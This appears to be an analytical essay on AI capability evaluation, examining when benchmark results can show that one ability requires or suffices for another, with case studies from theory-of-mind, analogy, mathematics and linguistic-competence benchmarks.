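Researchers can also disagree about which demands are auxiliary. In a letter-string analogy, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on these problems. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then used alphabets with some letters reordered. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools.

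Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible and add that people can look back at the printed alphabet, which makes the same demand easier for them to meet. A critic could answer that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy in general. The models in this dispute are several generations old. Counting should be much less of an obstacle for current models, which can write out long chains of reasoning and run code, but that doesn't settle whether counting is part of the capability.

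### Human standards and double standards

Millière and Rathkopf think evaluators treat language models unfairly. Psychologists accept that a person can succeed without competence, by cheating for instance, and can fail despite having it, because of nerves. Researchers are quick to explain away a language model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit "auxiliary oversight". They also criticize mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to dismiss successes reached by non-human methods. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which critics expect nearly perfect grammar from a model but dismiss people's errors as slips.

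Mitchell has the opposite worry, that success on benchmarks rarely predicts what models can do in the real world. Contamination and shortcuts are two reasons. Another is that tests designed for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for machines. A person who passes a medical licensing exam probably has many related abilities that the exam doesn't test, but a model that passes may not have them.

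Each position accepts that the error the other emphasizes does occur. Mitchell cites Hu and Frank's work as evidence that models can have a competence they fail to show, and says that ConceptARC produced such failures too. When given images instead of text, models sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. Millière and Rathkopf accept that models can be right for the wrong reasons. They and Mitchell disagree mostly about which error researchers neglect, and the neglected error could easily differ between the test of X and the test of Y.

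They also mean different things by having a capability. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a system could do under ideal conditions. They mention small networks that learned a general method for a kind of addition while memorised answers still interfered with their output. By this definition, such a network has the competence even though it can't yet do the task reliably. If a capability is instead what a system can reliably do, the network's failures show that it lacks the capability.

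If a model passes the test of Y but fails the test of X, someone can still defend the claim that Y requires X in two ways. They can argue, following Millière and Rathkopf, that the model has X but failed the test for an unrelated reason. Or they can argue, following Mitchell, that it used a shortcut to pass the test of Y without having Y. Either reply may be correct, but each needs its own evidence, such as a retest of X with fewer demands or a retest of Y with the shortcut removed. Otherwise no result could count against that claim.

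Validating a test once also isn't enough. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that validity belongs to a benchmark and a system together, so the same score can support different conclusions about models with different training. The test of X may therefore be valid for only some of the models in a table of 60.

### Networks of predicted relations

Psychologists usually check a test by comparing it with other tests. A test has convergent validity if it correlates with tests of the same or similar capabilities, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of different ones. In Kearns's example, if the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

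AI benchmarks often do badly on the discriminant check. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks correlate about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. So when a model passes a knowledge test and fails a reasoning test, the only difference may be that the reasoning test is harder. The general factor could produce these correlations even if the two capabilities differ, and Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove its effect.

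They also found that a shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. If the tests of X and Y use different formats, a model's trouble with one format can look like a dissociation. If they use the same format, the two capabilities can look more closely linked than they are. Evaluators can address both problems by testing each capability in two formats and checking whether the same models still appear as violating cases.

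Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, goes further and proposes defining each capability by its place in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations among capabilities and tests. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. Freiesleben's example comes from a leading theory of human intelligence. Reasoning, which includes tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would specify these relations first, then build the benchmarks, and then check whether models' scores fit.

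Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. Denny Borsboom's requires the capability to exist inside the system and cause the scores. That is hard to establish for language models, because researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score, but the account offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

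The network becomes a problem when the requirement being tested is one of its predicted relations. If the claim is that reasoning requires working memory, a model that reasons very well but has very poor working memory would be a violating case. Freiesleben calls this combination a mismatch between theory and data, and recommends often doubting the benchmarks first. If evaluators respond by revising the tests until no model shows this combination, the cell for violating cases will be empty because of those revisions.

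For example, suppose the evaluators have two candidate tests of reasoning, and 20 models pass each. Four of the models that pass test A fail the test of working memory, but none of those that pass test B do. If the evaluators choose test B because it fits the network better, they can't then cite the empty cell as evidence that reasoning requires working memory. The earlier calculations of how strongly an empty cell supports a requirement assume that nobody chose the tests by looking at that cell.

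The network predicts only a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory, which allows for exceptions, and Freiesleben is not defending a requirement. Freiesleben also accepts that the network may need revising for language models, since it comes from research on people. But the network defines reasoning, so revising it changes what "reasoning" means. Evaluators who found a case that violated the requirement could then change the test or the definition instead of giving up the requirement.

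*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a standard with a similar risk, under which a benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the mechanism behind the capability being tested. This is a sensible way to catch shortcuts. But if evaluators count X as part of the mechanism for Y, any system that passes the test of Y without X will count as evidence against the test, and "Y requires X" becomes true by definition.

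The simplest solution is to validate the tests without using the disputed relation. Evaluators could check the reasoning test against syllogisms and number sequences, and the working memory test against other memory tasks, and settle on both tests before comparing them. A violating case would then count against the requirement, because neither test would have been chosen on the basis of the predicted link. The general factor weakens these checks, so evaluators would need many of them. That is easier with models than with people because, as Freiesleben points out, researchers can readily run more benchmarks on the same models.

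## Models that have the component but fail the larger task

Evaluators most often report dissociations in which a model passes a test of X and fails a test of Y. This shows that X is not sufficient for Y, and later progress doesn't change that. If an early model wrote grammatical English but could not reason, grammatical English is not sufficient for reasoning in language models, even if every newer model does both. Models tend to go from passing only X to passing both tests as they improve, so evaluators can collect such cases for years without testing whether Y requires X.

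### Fluent language and the reasoning behind it

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of competence with language. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with a plural subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social understanding.

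"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" argues that models up to GPT-4 had largely mastered formal competence in English but were patchy at functional competence. On BLiMP, a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, against 89% for people. Models can also handle the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but have trouble inferring from them that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

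This is good evidence that formal competence was not sufficient for functional competence in those models. The gap has since narrowed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) noted in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that newer models reasoned much better because of intensive training after they had first learned to predict text.

Mahowald and colleagues also propose that models that use language as people do "would need to master both". This is close to true by definition, because a system that can't form or understand sentences can't use them to do anything. But it doesn't follow that reasoning requires language, and their evidence suggests that in people it does not. Some patients with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect.

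They add, more tentatively, that humanlike language use could require separate mechanisms for formal competence. Hanna and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in five models by finding the circuit for each of ten tasks, meaning the small part of the network that can do the task on its own. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but also little with each other. On a second measure, formal circuits did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones, which suggests some separation. Neither result shows that good functional competence requires separation. Showing that would require comparing models that have it with models that don't.

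### Form and function in "the" and "a"

Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) tested a similar distinction on the words "the" and "a" in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*. English speakers can put either word before almost any singular noun, so the test of form is whether a speaker uses both freely with nouns. The researchers measured the share of nouns that appear with both words and compared it with the share expected from a speaker who combines them freely.

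The test of function is whether the choice between "the" and "a" suits the conversation. If a mother asks about "the dog", a child talking about the same animal should also say "the dog", although "a dog" would be grammatical. The measure is how often speakers switch between "the" and "a" after someone else has used the same noun. Adults talking to each other switch 21.5% of the time.

Vázquez Martínez and Yang gave 45 models transcripts of 12 children aged two to three talking with their mothers. Wherever a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. A model passed if its figures did not differ significantly from the benchmark. The children and the mothers passed both tests. The full list of 49 model results breaks down as follows:

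| | Passes the test of function | Fails the test of function |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test of form | 2 | 28 |
| Fails the test of form | 1 | 18 |

The 28 results in the top right are good evidence that form is not sufficient for function, even without the four false passes. Those four models chose "a" almost every time and passed because the actual and expected shares were both close to zero. Several of the others switched about twice as often as people do, as if the conversation had no effect on their choices.

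But the table provides almost no evidence about whether function requires form, because only three results pass the test of function. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 1.2 of those three to fail the test of form, and one did. Even if none had failed, the evidence would have been weak, because that would happen 22% of the time if the two were unrelated.

The one apparent violation, t5-base, is also doubtful. It failed the test of form because it used both words with *more* nouns than expected (34.7% against 30.4%), which is weak evidence that it can't combine them freely. Vázquez Martínez and Yang conclude only that getting better at one of these skills doesn't guarantee the others, and the data support that. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the results don't show how today's leading models would do.

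### Single facts and combined facts

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues described a similar failure in question answering. A model may correctly answer who directed a film and where that person was born, yet give the wrong answer when asked where the film's director was born. They took the two-step questions for which a model answered both steps correctly and defined the compositionality gap as the share of these questions that it got wrong. In the GPT-3 family, the gap stayed at around 40% as the models grew.

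This design is well suited to showing that knowing the facts is not sufficient, because the component questions use the same facts as the larger question. But it excludes every case where the model got a component question wrong. The model may have answered the larger question correctly in some of those cases, and only those could count against the claim that the answer requires both facts.

Evaluators of long-text models often hide one sentence in a long document and ask the model to find it. A model that passes this test but fails at reasoning may still lack the kind of retrieval that the reasoning needs, because the planted sentence tends to stand out from the text around it, while a reasoning question may depend on several facts that don't. This weakens the evidence that the model can retrieve what it needs but can't reason with it.

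Du and colleagues avoided this problem by having models recite the relevant facts, so their results are better evidence that retrieval is not sufficient. The models they tested are old, but Jain and Velingker's results for GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 suggest that a gap remained in early 2026. None of these studies found a model that reasons well over long texts but can't retrieve from them, though they weren't designed to look for one.

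Supplying the component tests sufficiency more directly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) tested 12 models that handle both images and text on tasks that depend on earlier ones. Average accuracy on these tasks was 49.0%, and it rose to 68.8% when the models received the correct answers to the earlier tasks. Even with every listed prerequisite supplied, they still failed almost a third of the time.

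### Knowing what someone believes

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord et al., 2024) tests whether models can use what they infer about another person's mind. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

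The paper's updated version covers 21 models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all scored above 95% on questions about what a character knows, but at least 30 points lower on questions about what the character will do. Only o1-preview scored above 80% on the behaviour questions, at 84.1%. Inferring what someone knows was not enough to predict what they would do.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4% on mental states and 28.9% on behaviour. The behaviour score was below the 50% expected from guessing because the model usually chose what Mary would do if she *did* know about the mould, possibly because the story mentions the mould so prominently that reporting it seems like the relevant answer. Reminding the model what Mary knows raised the score to 63.2%, so at least part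 of the failure was in using the information. As Saxena and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the model already had everything else it needed.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *DialToM* (2026) tests whether models can infer the mental states of people in a dialogue and then use them to predict how the dialogue will continue. GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on the first task and only 15% to 17% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro scored only about four points higher than GPT-5 on the first task, but 80% to 87% on the second. GPT-5's slightly lower score on mental states therefore probably doesn't explain why its predictions were so much worse.

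The gap also depends on the test. On DynToM, which tests how well models track changing mental states, Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did 7.3 points better at reasoning about the changes than at identifying the states. This result is not a violating case, because the model got only 35.7% of the questions right overall and probably couldn't do either task reliably.

Gu and colleagues' account of how the three questions are related goes beyond their data. They write that judging Mary's behaviour "requires two levels of implicit reasoning", first predicting what she will do, which in turn relies on understanding what she knows. Their scores don't test this, and it seems doubtful that the judgement requires the prediction. The judgement question already includes the fact that Mary paid. To call that reasonable, a model needs to infer that she didn't know about the mould, but it doesn't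 need to have predicted that she would pay. A model might even predict the payment without inferring what Mary knows, because people who walk to a cashier usually pay.

Some weak models scored higher on judgement than on behaviour. Ministral-8B, for example, scored 50.0% on judgement and 26.9% on behaviour, but guessing would give 50% on judgement, so it is not a violating case either. In the experiments by Saxena and colleagues, worked examples raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 66.0%, while its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. This suggests that better prediction is not sufficient for better judgement, but again doesn't show whether it is necessary.

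A better test would be easy to run, because every story comes with all three questions. Researchers could take a model that judges well and count the stories where it judges correctly but predicts the wrong behaviour. If there were many more of these stories than guessing would produce, judgement would not require prediction.

### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the study tested whether it could also recognise examples of the concept, produce one, and edit a text to make it an example or stop it being one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't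 rhyme.

The failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The 0.55 is twice the actual error rate, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that guessing would score 1. The models misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined.

Whether this shows that X is not sufficient for Y depends on what X is. If X is the ability to state a definition, the models had it, and it was not sufficient for applying the concept. If X is understanding the concept, the models may have passed the test of X without having X. Mancoridis and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They argue that asking for a definition is a poor test of a model's understanding, because models can fail in ways that people don't. It is a good test for people, since a person who can define a haiku can usually recognise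 one.

In one test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency and o3-mini scored only 0.03, on a scale where random answers score 1. But consistency didn't guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and still had failure rates of 0.39 to 0.52 when applying concepts. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have much lower rates.

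The study provides no evidence that a model must be able to define a concept to apply it. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, and the failure rates exclude those cases, much as the compositionality gap excludes questions where the model missed a step. People can clearly apply concepts they can't define. For example, many children can tell that two words rhyme long before they can say what a rhyme is.

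### Crossed rankings on multi-step questions

Most of the cases so far compare two scores for the same model. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) instead compared how nine models rank on different parts of the same task. They used 2,417 questions that take two to four steps to answer. In one version, each model received the question, some paragraphs and a list of sub-questions. It had to answer every sub-question, cite the paragraphs that supported each answer, and mark which steps depended on which.

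The structure score measures how well the marked dependencies match the reference ones, and the answer score measures word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers. Both run from 0 to 1. The last column below is the total of the error categories in which Liu and colleagues recorded a wrong answer.

| Model | Structure score | Answer score | Questions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
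| Qwen3-8B | 0.970 | 0.504 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.465 | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.970 | 0.419 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.909 | 0.625 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0.981 | 0.468 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.991 | 0.697 | 32% |

Qwen3-32B scores higher than Llama-3.1-70B on structure (0.970 to 0.909) but lower on answers (0.419 to 0.625). A single ability that raises both scores can't produce this reversal, so a second factor must affect at least one of them. The same reversal appears on a second set of 498 questions, where Llama-3.1-70B has the lowest structure score of five models (0.748) and the highest answer score (0.859), while Qwen3-32B scores 0.932 on structure and 0.691 on answers.

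But that second factor may partly be a matter of wording. Counting shared words penalises a model that writes "She was born in Paris" when the reference answer is "Paris". In the last column, Qwen3-32B is only three points behind Llama-3.1-70B, and GPT-5 is ahead of it. Liu and colleagues point out that larger Qwen models have lower answer scores, and conclude that answering doesn't improve with scale as structure does. Yet the share of questions with a wrong answer falls from 61% to 49% as the models grow. This measure is cruder, since a question with one wrong answer counts the same as a question with four, but it suggests that the decline in answer scores reflects a change in how the models phrase their answers.

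The structure scores also depend on the prompt. In a simpler version where models only had to mark the dependencies, changing the example of the output format raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.899 to 0.940 and left Qwen3-32B's almost unchanged, at 0.987. Qwen3-32B stayed ahead, so the crossing is probably real but smaller than it appears in the main scores.

Even a large crossing wouldn't show that good answers require good structure. If neither marking dependencies nor answering sub-questions requires the other, Llama-3.1-70B could be better at one and Qwen3-32B at the other. The same scores could also occur if good answers require a structure score of at least 0.70 plus skill at reading the paragraphs. Both models score above 0.70 on both sets of questions, so the better reader could still score higher on answers.

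To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need models that score below the minimum, but none of the nine scored below 0.70 in this version of the task. If the minimum were 0.80, Llama-3.1-70B would be a counterexample, because it had the best answers on the second set of questions with a structure score of 0.748. The result therefore depends on where the threshold is set, and nobody set it in advance.

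The counts for individual questions are more informative. On 152 questions, Llama-3.1-70B got the answers and the evidence right but marked the wrong dependencies. Liu and colleagues say the marked dependencies don't show how the model reached its answers, because it may use one step to answer another and then fail to mark the connection, so these questions can't be counted as violating cases. In a separate experiment, giving Llama-3.1-70B the correct dependencies along with the sub-questions barely changed its accuracy (56.2% against 55.0%), so not knowing the dependencies probably wasn't what limited it.

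The counts also show that when questions were already broken into steps, models made mistakes on the steps far more often than they got only the final answer wrong. Only the final answer was wrong on 3 to 23 of the 2,417 questions, depending on the model. This test is easier than the one Press and colleagues used, because the models were given the sub-questions and the relevant text, so it doesn't show that the compositionality gap has closed.

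Liu and colleagues define a dependency between two steps to mean that answering the second requires the answer to the first, and they say that errors therefore carry forward to every later step. But each model got the final answer right on between 58 and 172 questions despite getting an intermediate step wrong. Some of the intermediate answers counted as wrong may have been correct but worded differently. In other cases, the model may have found the final answer in the paragraphs without needing the earlier step.

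## Models that succeed without the presumed prerequisite

There are four possible explanations when a model passes the test of Y but fails the test of X, an apparent counterexample to the claim that Y requires X. Y may never have required X. The model may lack Y and have passed through a shortcut or a remembered answer. The model may have X, but the test missed it. Or X may be part of the usual way of doing Y, and this model does Y another way.

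The two scores fit all four readings equally well, so choosing between them takes a further result:

| Reading | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Y never required X | Systems that normally have X keep Y when they lose X |
| The model doesn't have Y | It fails new questions that block the shortcut |
| The model has X | It passes a fair test of X with clearer wording or another format |
| The model does Y another way | It fails when its substitute for X is unavailable, while systems that use X still succeed |

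If the model lacks Y or has X, its results don't refute the claim that Y requires X. If Y never required X, the claim is false. If the model does Y by a different method that doesn't need X, the claim is false for any class that includes the model, but it may still hold for a narrower class, such as people. Psychologists who argued about patient KF were choosing among similar explanations.

### Understanding intentions without taking perspectives

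*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, to test 230 models that handle both images and text. The abilities follow Jean Piaget's stages of child development and range from knowing that hidden objects still exist to understanding intentions and using tools.

Perspective-taking comes before understanding intentions in this scheme, and Li and colleagues write that the second "largely depends" on the first. Their perspective-taking questions build on Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child looks at a model landscape and picks the picture that shows what someone on another side sees. The intention questions ask what people in a scene are trying to do. Some of the scores were:

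| | Perspective-taking | Understanding intentions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 85% |
| o1 | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29% | 80% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 69% | 28% |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 83% | 31% |

GPT-4o did slightly better than people on intentions but less than half as well as people on perspectives. Of the 30 models with published scores, 23 did better on intentions than on perspectives, as GPT-4o did.

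The other seven did much better on perspectives. If their scores are right, this is a double dissociation, but I am wary of those scores.

The seven models come from several developers, yet all score between 24% and 35% on intentions. But Li and colleagues describe reasoning models in their text as close to the ceiling on that ability. A scoring error seems at least as likely as a shared weakness.

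The evidence that children need perspective-taking to understand intentions is also weaker than the scheme suggests. Li and colleagues note that children learn to imagine other perspectives between about three and six, and fully grasp intentions at around 12. But one ability can come before another without supporting it. One study they cite for the dependency found that ten-month-old babies, who are years away from passing the three-mountain task, infer how much someone values a goal from how hard that person works to reach it.

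An earlier study by largely the same team, *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), found that all 37 models tested beat chance at understanding intentions but none did at perspective-taking, and that the two scores were uncorrelated (0.03). The team suggested that understanding intentions may not require perspective-taking, because a viewer can learn which actions go with which surroundings. In the later study, Li and colleagues lean instead towards the view that models pass tests of the harder abilities partly by pattern matching, and so don't fully have those abilities.

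Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, defend the dependency as a developmental one. They argue that people reason robustly because their complex abilities grew out of simple ones, and that models break down under small changes because theirs did not. They accept that this explanation may fail if intelligence is "multiply realizable", meaning that different kinds of system can achieve it in different ways.

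An analysis of the task suggests that inferring intentions in many everyday scenes doesn't require taking the other person's visual perspective. If a man reaches for a cup, a viewer can infer that he wants a drink without working out how the cup looks from his side of the table. Other intentions do depend on viewpoint. If a woman sitting opposite asks for "the card with the 6", she may want the one that looks like a 9 to the viewer. A benchmark that scored these two kinds of question separately would test the dependency much better than one that averaged them.

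### Weak correlations and strong predictions

Two of Li and colleagues' findings seem to conflict. They report that many correlations between abilities from different stages are weak, often below 0.4, and conclude that models lack the scaffolding that links early and late abilities in children. Yet they also report that simple core abilities strongly predict scores on nearly all of 26 public benchmarks and on nine higher-level abilities from another benchmark, which they take as support for the view that core knowledge is essential to higher-level reasoning.

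The two findings differ partly because "core abilities" means different things in each. The weak correlations mainly involve early abilities, such as knowing that objects persist. The predictions use all 12 core abilities, including complex ones such as mechanical reasoning and tool use. The general factor in model scores could explain much of the remaining difference.

Neither finding is strong evidence about whether one ability requires another, because correlations are a poor test of that. The two findings don't conflict for perspective-taking, which correlates weakly with the later abilities and is one of the two abilities that fail to predict the public benchmarks. The evidence against the dependency comes from individual models such as GPT-4o.

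### Questions with reversed answers

To check whether models' successes were real, Li and colleagues paired 45 of their questions with altered versions that have the opposite answer. One original question is about the width of a bridge that stretches out to sea. The bridge has a constant width but looks narrower in the distance, and a viewer has to know that this is an effect of perspective. In the altered picture, the bridge really does get narrower, while the question, the viewing angle and the surroundings stay the same.

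A model that can apply the principle should answer both versions correctly. One that has memorised the usual answer will get only the original right. One that treats distant things as really shrinking will get only the altered version right, by accident. Li and colleagues found many models of each of the last two kinds. GPT-4o, for example, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. It still explained the narrowing as an illusion when shown the bridge that really narrows.

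This is a good way to test whether a model lacks the target ability, but 45 pairs are too few to settle the question for intentions. If they cover all 12 abilities, there are fewer than four pairs per ability. A model that understands perspective can also get an altered question wrong because it doesn't notice the taper.

To test GPT-4o's 85% score on intentions, researchers would need many pairs of pictures that show similar actions with different intentions. One picture might show someone reaching for a full cup at breakfast, and the other the same person reaching for a dirty cup beside an open dishwasher. If GPT-4o inferred in both cases that the person wanted a drink, it would seem to be using a shortcut.

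### Newer models and the hidden block

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, gave nine newer models different tests of the same two abilities. They tested perspective-taking with the Director Task, which psychologists designed for people. A "director" stands across a table from the model, and a partition hides one block from the director. If the director asks for the largest block and that block is the hidden one, the model should move the largest block the director can see.

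Each model faced 12 scenes. In separate prompts, it had to name the blocks the director could see, choose a block to move, and do both in that order. These are the numbers of correct answers for six of the nine:

| Model | Names the visible blocks | Moves the right block | Moves the right block after naming them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
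| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these models failed the original test (middle column), but at least three of those can take another person's perspective, since they succeeded once the prompt drew attention to what the director could see (last column). The original test therefore understates how many of the models have this ability.

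In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in a similar test. Asking which blocks the director could see made six GPT models *more* likely to move the hidden block, by 12 to 88 percentage points. Without the question, five of the six chose it at most 7% of the time. GPT-5.5 was one of those five, although it had chosen the hidden block in 10 of 12 scenes in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests differ in wording, labels and scenes, and Guo and colleagues also let the models reason before answering.

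The models mostly identified what the director could see. When asked "Which number will you move?", Qwen3.8-27B, whose written reasoning is available, chose the hidden block 334 times. In 318 of those cases, it had correctly identified in its reasoning that the director couldn't see the block. It seems to have interpreted the question as being about its own view. When asked instead which block the director *meant*, it reasoned from its own view in only 1 of 800 replies.

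Guo and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and is referring only to visible ones. With this sentence, fewer than 1% of replies correctly described what the director sees but still chose the hidden block. This is strong evidence that the models had the ability and the test missed it. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, may not need the added sentence, since it chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies to the original prompt.

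These tests concern *what* another person can see, whereas the three-mountain task concerns *how* things look to that person, which is harder, and failures on it may be more genuine. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 models a card with characters on it and a toy monkey on the other side, and asked what the monkey sees. The models averaged 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and about three-quarters of their answers repeated the camera's view. In a further test, 24 models scored 90% on recognising that the monkey's view differs, but only 26% on rotating the characters when no other viewpoint was involved. A model that can't rotate the characters probably can't work out what they look like from the other side.

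The answer key may be wrong, however. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey facing its back, and count "p" as the correct answer for "d". That would be right if the card lay flat between two viewers. From behind an upright card, the monkey would see the mirror image "b" if the card were transparent, and no letter if it were opaque.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that rotation is necessary for this kind of perspective-taking because scores on the two correlate at 0.75. By the same reasoning, recognising that the monkey has a different view would be unnecessary, since its correlation with perspective-taking is only 0.01, yet they define the task as needing both abilities. The best of the 103 models scored 34% on perspective-taking, so none could do it reliably, and their scores can't show which abilities it requires.

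Zhang and colleagues' other test gives some reason to doubt that models understand intentions as well as CoreCognition suggests. They used silent animations in which two triangles move in ways that people describe as coaxing or mocking. The nine models' descriptions averaged 2.3 out of 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. Everyday scenes contain objects and settings that hint at what someone wants, but these animations have none. If models rely on those hints, they should do worse without them while people still do well. That result would favour the view that models succeed by another route.

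But the models received each animation as 16 still frames in a single image. For the four models that Zhang and colleagues checked, reversing the order of the frames barely changed the average score. The models may not have followed the movement at all, in which case the test is weak evidence of how well they understand intentions.

### Prerequisites in school mathematics

Mathematics seems a better place to look for requirements, because teachers have already worked out which topics build on which. Knowledge Space Theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in the 1980s, describes what a learner knows as a set of concepts, K, called a knowledge state. A valid state must be closed under prerequisites:

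if c is in K and b is a prerequisite of c, then b is in K.

If multiplication requires addition, a state that contains multiplication but not addition is invalid. The theory therefore assumes that true violations don't occur, and treats apparent ones as lucky guesses or careless errors.

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, used the theory to compare eight models with 18,066 students on 4,118 questions. GPT-4.1-mini matched each question to concepts in New York State's mathematics standards, which also specify each concept's prerequisites. One question counts as a prerequisite of another if every concept in the first is a prerequisite of some concept in the second. On average, a question had about 16 prerequisite questions.

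For each question q that a learner answered correctly, Cui and colleagues calculated the Prerequisite Satisfaction Ratio:

PSR(q) = (prerequisite questions of q answered correctly) / (all prerequisite questions of q)

If every success rests on its prerequisites, the ratio should be close to 1. The table shows the ratio pooled over all correct answers, and how often it was exactly 1:

| | Accuracy on all questions | Pooled ratio | Correct answers with every prerequisite passed |
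|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.217 | 0.299 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.716 | 0.790 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 31% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.925 | 0.939 | 48% |
| Students | 0.796 | 0.936 | 73% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is fragmented and that models may often get correct answers from surface patterns. For example, they think a model that solves 3 × 3 but fails 3 + 3 is unlikely to be reasoning. They are probably right, but many people also know 3 × 3 from memory.

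The ratios look less damning when compared with plain accuracy. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 93.9% of the prerequisites of questions it got right and 92.5% of all questions, so a correct answer is almost no extra evidence that it passed the prerequisites. Its knowledge could have no structure, but a model that had mastered every concept and made random slips on 7.5% of questions would show the same pattern, because its errors would be unrelated to prerequisites.

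Such a model would also often miss at least one prerequisite. With 16 per question, it would pass them all only 0.925¹⁶, or 29%, of the time. The real model passed them all 48% of the time, but 16 is an average, and the number of prerequisites varies a lot between questions, which could explain the difference. If half the questions had two prerequisites and half had 30, random slips would also give 48%.

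Results on a smaller set of questions, whose concepts the researchers had checked by hand, fit this explanation well. These questions had 7.7 prerequisites on average, so if the best model failed prerequisites only through random slips, it should have passed all of them for about 55% of its correct answers. It did so for 55.7%. Its apparent violations therefore give little reason to think it lacks the prerequisites. Researchers could test this by giving it several new questions on each concept it seemed to miss.

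Mistral-7B, the weakest model, passed fewer than a fifth of the prerequisites for 30% of the questions it answered correctly. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, so some of these correct answers are probably guesses, and the model may not have had the target capability.

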